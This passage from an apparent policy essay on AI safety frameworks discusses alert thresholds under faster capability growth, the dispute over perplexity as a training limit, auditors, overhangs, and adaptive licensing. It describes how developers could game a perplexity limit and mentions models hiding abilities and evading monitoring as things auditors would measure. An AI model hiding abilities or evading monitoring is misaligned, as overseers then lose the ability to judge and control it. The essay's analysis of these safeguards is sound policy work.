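| Proof needed to loosen | At two rounds in a row, the tester is at least 90% sure that the looser rule leaves an adequate buffer. |
| Public record | We publish the estimate, its range, the tester's name, and the old and new rules. |

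The framework needs a capability measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, rather than a score out of 100.

If *d* is the doubling time in months and *t* is the number of months between tests, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) from one test to the next. The alert threshold must be no higher than the capability threshold divided by that factor. When *d* and *t* are both six months, the factor is 2 and the alert threshold is 50% of the capability threshold, as the company assumed.

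Suppose the tester finds that the measure is doubling every four months. In the six months between tests, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.83. In the worst case, a model is just under the alert threshold at one round, reaches the capability threshold four months later, and is at about 141% of the capability threshold (50% × 2.83) by the next round. The company would have been using a dangerous model for two months without knowing.

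To avoid this, the company can lower the alert threshold to about 35%, since 1/2.83 = 0.354, or keep it at 50% and test every four months. At this pace, a model would set off the alert two months earlier at 35% than at 50%, so the company would have to begin its expensive closer examinations sooner. Testing every four months requires three rounds a year instead of two, and the teams may become rushed.

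The new threshold also has to apply to results the company already has. A model that scored 40% at the last round passed under the old rule. At the new pace, it would reach the capability threshold in about 5.3 months, before the next six-month round. If the company applied the 35% threshold only from the next round, it would miss the model that the change was meant to catch.

The pace of AI progress has changed this much before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. The article also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. The table applies speed-ups of this size to the invented company.

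| Speed-up | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert threshold, if tests stay six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2.00 times | 50% |
| 40% | 4.3 months | 2.64 times | 38% |
| 50% (the worked case) | 4 months | 2.83 times | 35% |
| 90% | 3.2 months | 3.73 times | 27% |

The 90% row is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI's index doesn't count doublings. But a company that had based its buffer on the pace of 2023 could easily have found it too small by 2025. Changes of pace are also much clearer in hindsight, so the company has good reason to tighten its rule based on the best estimate instead of waiting for certainty.

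To loosen the rule, the company would need more than a new best estimate. Suppose the tester later estimates a doubling time of eight months, which would permit an alert threshold of 59%, but thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the true doubling time is five months or less. At five months, the measure would grow 2.3-fold between rounds, and even a 50% threshold would be too high. The company would have to keep the stricter rule but could try again with better data.

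The clause allows no time for the tests themselves. If they take a month, the relevant gap is seven months, and the alert threshold should be just under 30% for a four-month doubling time. The clause also assumes growth is fairly smooth, so it would not help much if a new training method raised the measure eightfold in a few weeks. The company should list smooth growth as a separate assumption with its own response, such as testing immediately after any major change in method.

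### Evidence that nobody foresaw

A company can't name an observation that it hasn't imagined. Nobody at Anthropic would have written a clause about biological filters on the platforms its contractors used, because anyone who had thought of the problem would have switched the filters on.

But a company can name a type of failure without predicting the particular case. Anthropic could have written that it would revise its rules on where an important safeguard must run if it found that safeguard switched off anywhere for more than a month. The other surprises of 2026 also contradicted assumptions that somebody could have listed, such as that tests can tell better models from worse ones, or that a company monitors its riskiest work most closely. This is easier to see afterwards. RAND's exercise of imagining that an assumption has already failed helps here because planners don't have to think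 the failure is likely, or even know how it would happen.

Some surprises will still fit no category. For these, a company needs a general clause like the EU code's, which requires a review whenever there is reasonable doubt about the framework's adequacy. The specific clauses should add to that duty rather than replace it, because a company that revised its framework only for listed reasons would be worse off than one with no list.

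Another response is to choose a measure general enough that nobody has to foresee the specific danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. The debate that followed is a good test of the next objection, that companies will game any measure they name.

### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, then:

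log-perplexity = the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

Lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss because it measures the result of pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text before any reinforcement learning.

Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. In it, Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing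 for them yet. The limit is therefore supposed to work even if nobody has thought of the right test.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

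The first drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

| Comparison | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost identical | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

GPT-4.5 would have been the first to reach a limit on loss, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scores 22 points apart.

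OpenAI's own data support this. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 on this measure, despite coming out nearly three years after it. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would apparently have held up GPT-4.5 and let through nearly everything else OpenAI released in that time. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the measurements.)

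Kaplan's second point is that companies could easily raise a model's log-perplexity without making the model weaker. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.60 and the limit is a minimum of 0.68. The company makes the model put a tenth of its probability on nonsense. Every correct token now gets 0.9 times its old probability, which adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity. The model scores 0.705 and appears to be within the limit, and the company can remove the nonsense whenever it likes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a simpler example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

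An auditor would spot either trick, but Larsen and colleagues worry about less obvious cases. A company might change how it divides text into tokens for ordinary technical reasons, and the perplexity would change as well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models already use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and another divides it into 130, and both find the whole passage equally hard to predict, the second model's log-perplexity will be 23% lower. (Measuring per character instead of per token would fix most of this.)

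The third drawback is that companies that agree to limit only pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could therefore increase the danger while complying with the limit.

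#### What the dispute means for named measures

Kaplan's objections to perplexity as a sole limit are convincing, but they don't show that companies should avoid naming measures, since companies can game vague standards too. Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least gives a definite number. They support Pachocki's proposal on balance and expect outsiders would notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time.

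The two chief scientists' views are also closer than they might seem. Pachocki lists the proposal's neglect of later training as one of its weaknesses, and he never suggested relying on perplexity alone. Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Gaming four measures is harder than gaming one, especially if outsiders run some of the tests and the company doesn't know exactly what those tests contain.

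An even more useful clause would state what evidence would show that the measure itself is wrong. For example, developers could agree to stop using loss as the main limit if two models with nearly the same loss differ by more than ten points in overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 would already have met that condition in 2024. Kaplan's figures, which are now one company's argument against a rival's proposal, would then count as evidence for revision under a rule that both companies had accepted.

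Someone would still have to judge whether a company has complied with the rule, and Pachocki doesn't name anyone in his essay. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors who can read the training methods and data, and perhaps train a model further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. Few companies would welcome that, but without a check like this, a perplexity limit would depend largely on companies' good faith.

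### Rules that keep mistakes in place

A precise rule can also be wrong, and this was part of Holden Karnofsky's case for making Anthropic's policy more flexible. A company that commits to such a rule might keep addressing the wrong risk, just as a regulator that targeted total suspended particles might have kept reducing black smoke while smaller particles did most of the harm.

The air-quality programme avoided this because its reviews could replace the measure as well as the limit. A revision clause should allow the same. The worked clause fixes the reason for the alert threshold rather than the 35% figure, so the threshold changes when the pace does. The company could also put an expiry date on the clause, after which it would have to defend the clause again or replace it.

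Even with a better measure, a limit that turns out to be too strict can be dangerous to drop. While it is in force, companies' researchers keep finding better methods that they can't yet use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call this buildup an overhang. If the companies then relax the limit, they can apply all these methods at once, and their models may quickly catch up with where they would have been without it. The evidence for loosening the limit would therefore have to cover this jump as well as the models that exist under the old limit, and it would often be wise to loosen it in stages.

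### A company judging its own case

An honest company can still misjudge its own results, particularly if one answer would delay a major release. The worked clause addresses this with an outside tester and a published estimate. The tester has to report a number and a range, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe, and the company has less room to argue once it has published the number. The EPA divides the work in a similar way, with outside scientists checking the evidence and officials setting the standard.

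This only partly solves the problem. The company would still choose the tester, pay for the work or provide the access, and decide what to redact. It could also delay the tests. A regulator could take over some of these decisions, but California's law doesn't require any outside check, and critics of an AI company couldn't necessarily sue over a missed deadline, as critics of the EPA did. For now, the most realistic penalty for ignoring a published measurement is embarrassment, which matters to a company that wants to be trusted but is much weaker than a court order.

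### Discouraging companies from committing at all

If a company knows that it will need strong evidence to drop a precaution, it may decide not to adopt it. This is probably the most serious objection, because most of these commitments are voluntary and the law penalises companies for breaking the ones they publish. Requiring strong evidence to loosen commitments could leave the public with fewer and vaguer promises.

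Drug regulators have faced a similar problem. If they demand complete evidence before approving a drug, patients wait for years, but if they approve it early, they may have to withdraw something that people depend on. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes a compromise called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves the drug earlier, with conditions and for a limited group of patients, then closely monitors how they do and changes the licence in response.

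AI companies could treat new precautions the same way. A company unsure whether an expensive control on its own staff was worthwhile could state what result would justify dropping it, then adopt it for a year and record what it cost and what it caught. If the company then dropped the control for that reason, it would be following its policy rather than retreating from it. Anthropic might have had less difficulty with its sixfold buffer if the 2023 policy had described the buffer as a trial, to be replaced if the tests couldn't measure it.

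The standard of proof for changing a rule should also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The 90% requirement assumes that loosening a rule wrongly is nine times as bad as keeping it unnecessarily. For a rule about how often to publish a report, the two mistakes might be equally bad, and the company could change the rule if the evidence favored doing so even slightly. Only a few rules, such as those on releasing weights or skipping tests for catastrophic abilities, need much stronger evidence.

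Some companies would still commit to less than they do now. The public would lose less from this if those companies can already drop a precaution whenever it becomes inconvenient, since they haven't promised much by adopting it.
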